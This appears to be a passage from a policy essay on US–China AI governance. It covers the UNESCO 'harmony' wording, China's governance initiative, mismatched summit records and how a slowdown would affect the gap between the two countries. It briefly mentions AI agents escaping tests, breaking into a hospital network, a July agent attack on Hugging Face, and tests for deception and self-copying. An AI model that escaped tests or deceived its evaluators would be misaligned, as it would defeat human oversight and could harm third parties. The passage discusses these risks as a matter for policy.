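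The forecasters would need to agree on what to watch for, and there is already some agreement. The Chinese standard includes deception, self-copying and self-modification, and Western alignment researchers test for all three.

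## What the differences mean for international dialogue

Governments that agree on what to watch for can still fail to agree on a text because of a single word. One example is Zeng Yi's attempt to put a Chinese idea into a United Nations document.

### "Harmony" at UNESCO

Zeng belonged to the expert group that worked on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, adopted in November 2021. He wanted the recommendation to include "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. As lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, he had already called for "optimising symbiosis" between people and AI. He also told the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, that we should move beyond human-centred principles because future AI might become conscious and people would have to change too.

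According to Zhu, several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved the proposal, but others would not accept the expressions "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The final draft, which all 193 member states adopted, used "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead. It also included a statement that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

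Zhu does not explain the objection, but both expressions are Party slogans. "Shared future" is Xi's main foreign policy phrase, and "harmonious society" was a slogan of his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Chinese internet users joke that a deleted post has "been harmonised". A delegate could like Zeng's idea and still refuse to sign a document that used Beijing's language.

The new wording also changed the idea. Zeng wanted people to coexist with AI itself, but in the adopted text people, animals and nature coexist, and AI might threaten them. It is hard to tell whether the delegates objected to Zeng's idea or lost it while fixing the vocabulary.

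### Fairness for developing countries

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is a bid to set the terms of the discussion. It says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposes ideological blocs, and it opposes using monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to cut other countries off from the AI supply chain. It also encourages open-source AI, calls for developing countries to have a bigger say, and supports talks on an international AI body under the UN.

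*为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance", 2024) collects five short essays defending the initiative. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argues that digitalisation will widen the gap between North and South, and that AI should not be a winner-takes-all contest. Li adds that China understands this from its own long experience as a developing country.

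The argument deserves a serious answer because open models can give poor countries more control over the AI they use. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in local languages can download an open Chinese model, adapt it and keep it, whereas a company in California could raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

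But this is fairness between states. A journalist whose government buys a system to monitor the press gains nothing from that government's equal right to buy it, and the phrase "whatever its social system" discourages other countries from raising the matter. The clause on supply chains also serves China, one of the two leading AI powers and the main target of American chip controls. China does not always follow the principle itself. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need.

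American negotiators would be mistaken to dismiss the initiative as propaganda, because most UN members are developing countries, and many would vote for its demands whatever China's motives are.

### What the spokesman called fearmongering

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. On Monday a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for its view. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) gave the English version of spokesman Guo Jiakun's reply, and newspapers around the world repeated the word "fear-mongering".

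In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo criticises those who "spread all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). The report also includes the reporter's question, which mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. The English report omits that claim. An English reader would conclude that Beijing thinks warnings about AI are scaremongering, while a Chinese reader could conclude that Beijing was objecting to being called a threat, an old complaint in Chinese diplomacy.

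The Chinese headline refers to "AI threat narratives", which supports the English reading, so Guo may have meant both. But in both versions, Guo neither mentioned extinction nor denied that AI could be dangerous. The same month, China published the third edition of its AI safety framework, with an English version. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control. "Fearmongering" is therefore a poor summary of the Chinese position.

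### Two records of one meeting

Official contact on AI between China and the United States grew quickly in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

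It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But when the foreign minister, Wang Yi, briefed Chinese reporters on the visit, he spoke of the "China–US AI dialogue mechanism" and used the ordinary Chinese word for AI throughout, according to Xinhua.

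Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The main sources for what they said about AI are Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and an interview that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne published Reuters' report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

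| Subject | Chinese record | American and press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xi says both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions |
| Guardrails | No mention | BigGo Finance reports agreement on "minimum guardrails" |
| Superintelligence | Trump lists it with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation | BigGo Finance reports that Trump said both leaders were very interested in it, without defining it |
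| Chips | No mention | Bessent says Trump took a "very firm line" |

The short BigGo Finance news summary *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the guardrails but does not explain what they are.

The military agreement would be the most important result if both sides stood by it. Governments leave things out of their records for many reasons, so China's silence is not a denial. But China had other chances to mention the agreement that day. Xinhua's report of Wang Yi's press briefing in Shenzhen mentions AI only in connection with jobs, public services and growth. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint Peace Declaration, which repeats that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought but does not mention AI.

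In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this. For now, a negotiator should treat the 2024 agreement as a shared commitment and Bessent's statement as an American claim that fits Chinese policy, since the 2023 initiative asks major powers to be cautious with military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a sentence in both governments' records of that meeting would settle whether China shares the commitment Bessent described.

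Bessent's version is also loose. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" operations. If a commander approves one order and 500 drones then choose their own targets, his condition is arguably met because a human was involved, but few people would say the drones remained under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

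### Words that need checking

The term "super intelligence" now causes the most confusion. Chinese philosophers and American alignment researchers use it to mean AI far more capable than people, while the Trump administration prefers it as a name for AI in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could therefore deal only with current problems such as chatbot fraud.

When Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's "security risks", the Chinese word translated as "security" is *anquan*, which could equally mean "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, even when they are expressed in the same words.

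According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. An American who searched Chinese papers for that phrase could wrongly conclude that nobody in China was working on it.

### Why "slow down" can sound like "stay behind"

Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure of ability and the best Chinese model scores 94. Suppose also that American laboratories gain 1 point a month and Chinese laboratories gain 1.5, because following is easier than leading. These invented figures illustrate how much depends on the kind of slowdown.

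| Arrangement | American gain per month | Chinese gain per month | Months until China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Both go at half speed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Half speed, plus tighter chip controls on China | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |

Halving everyone's speed doubles the time China spends behind, even though it sounds even-handed. The third row is closest to Amodei's proposal, which combined a slower pace with tighter export controls. A Chinese official could believe Amodei is honest and still see that this arrangement would make the American lead permanent.

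A ceiling would suit China, but the United States would give up its lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave Chinese officials another reason to think of the third row.

Suspicion was already high in July, when Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, by contrast, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them too. Speeding up to find out would be risky. Thorbecke points out that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, the kind of system behind the July attack on Hugging Face,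 and that a recent DeepSeek paper calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy".

A proposal to slow AI development would have a better chance in China if it specified what would happen to the gap between Chinese and American AI. The two governments could, for example, tie limits on AI systems to their level of ability and relax some chip controls for companies that accept inspection. American politics makes such an offer unlikely at present, and nobody has yet shown how inspectors would measure a system's ability.

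### Does the Western playbook transfer?

*The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that the familiar Western methods of open letters, public resignations, warnings of extinction and pressure on legislators do not carry over.

There is a good case for this view. Chinese employees who publicly denounced their company would run greater risks than Americans do, and Chinese voters cannot pressure the legislature. American executives issue their warnings alongside demands for export controls. Chinese scientists also know which phrases appeal to foreign journal editors and conference organizers, so a sentence about catastrophic risk in an English paper may be only politeness. And a country that wants to lead in AI has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it in second place.

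Several facts count against the stronger claim that Chinese elites do not take the danger seriously. Chinese scientists gave many of their warnings in Chinese, to Chinese audiences. *Qiushi* has mentioned the possibility of human extinction, and the new safety framework lists AI that speeds up its own development as a concern. These concerns developed through expert committees and official documents, without a mass campaign. Such campaigning has not fully worked in America. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

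The methods probably transfer badly and the evidence much better. A Chinese engineer can dismiss an essay by Amodei as lobbying, but would find it harder to dismiss a log of a Chinese model escaping a test on the engineer's own machines. If the strong form of the post's claim is right, Chinese policy should stay the same even after an accident with a Chinese model. If officials instead respond by requiring tests or halting a release, the obstacle was the source of the warnings.

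### Where to begin

The incident channel is the most useful tool the two governments already have. Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, distinguishes unintentional risks, which technical measures can prevent, from intentional ones, which they cannot. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers. A call within the hour could stop them from treating an accident as an act of state. But the call might go unanswered, as Thorbecke recalls happened when the Pentagon tried a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon crisis and Beijing declined the call. The two sides should therefore test the channel regularly with simulated incidents and let laboratories' technical staff talk to each other directly.

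Misuse by criminals and terrorists should also be a fairly easy topic. Wang Yi said in September that both leaders wanted to prevent it, and the two countries already cooperate against online fraud. The 2024 agreement covers human control of nuclear weapons, so negotiators could move on from there to defining "major" military operations.

International cooperation on technical tests for deception and self-copying is harder, because a good test can reveal what a model is able to do. Engineers could begin by sharing their methods but not their results.

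Talks on other subjects will have to wait. Xinhua's Russian service reported that Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss global rules and standards, but Trump's opposition makes that unlikely. Neither side will soon trade away its position on chips, and China will not negotiate over what its chatbots may say about the Party.

### How much weight to give scholars

A negotiator who relied on Zeng's academic writing would have wrongly expected China to argue against human-centred AI. Zeng is a prominent adviser, and one of his ideas entered a set of Beijing principles and then, in altered form, a UN text. But the first principle in Xi's 2023 initiative is that AI should be "people-centred" (以人为本), and Xi has called for human control ever since.

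An article that appears before an official document may have influenced it, but one that appears afterwards usually explains or defends it. Li Yan's and Lang's essays came out in May 2024, seven months after the initiative, so they should count as evidence of how China justifies its policy, not of what it will do next. They should also count as one piece of evidence rather than two, because the same editor at the China Social Sciences Network prepared both from interviews. Ten days after the May summit ended, a research centre at Fudan University called it a step towards a more "pragmatic" dialogue on AI, which should likewise count as justification rather than a guide to future policy.

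A minister's words or a sentence in both governments' records should count for more than scholarly articles as evidence of what China will sign. Scholars are more useful for predicting objections. Amodei could have learned from Chinese articles on monopoly and technological dependence how a slowdown combined with chip controls would sound in China. Scholars also hold many seats on the committees that draft China's AI principles, so a delegation should read the work of the scholars it is about to meet, and could informally show a few of them its draft first. If someone on the other side had read Zeng's draft in this way, he might have learned that "harmony" would fail while he could still find a word that kept AI in the sentence.
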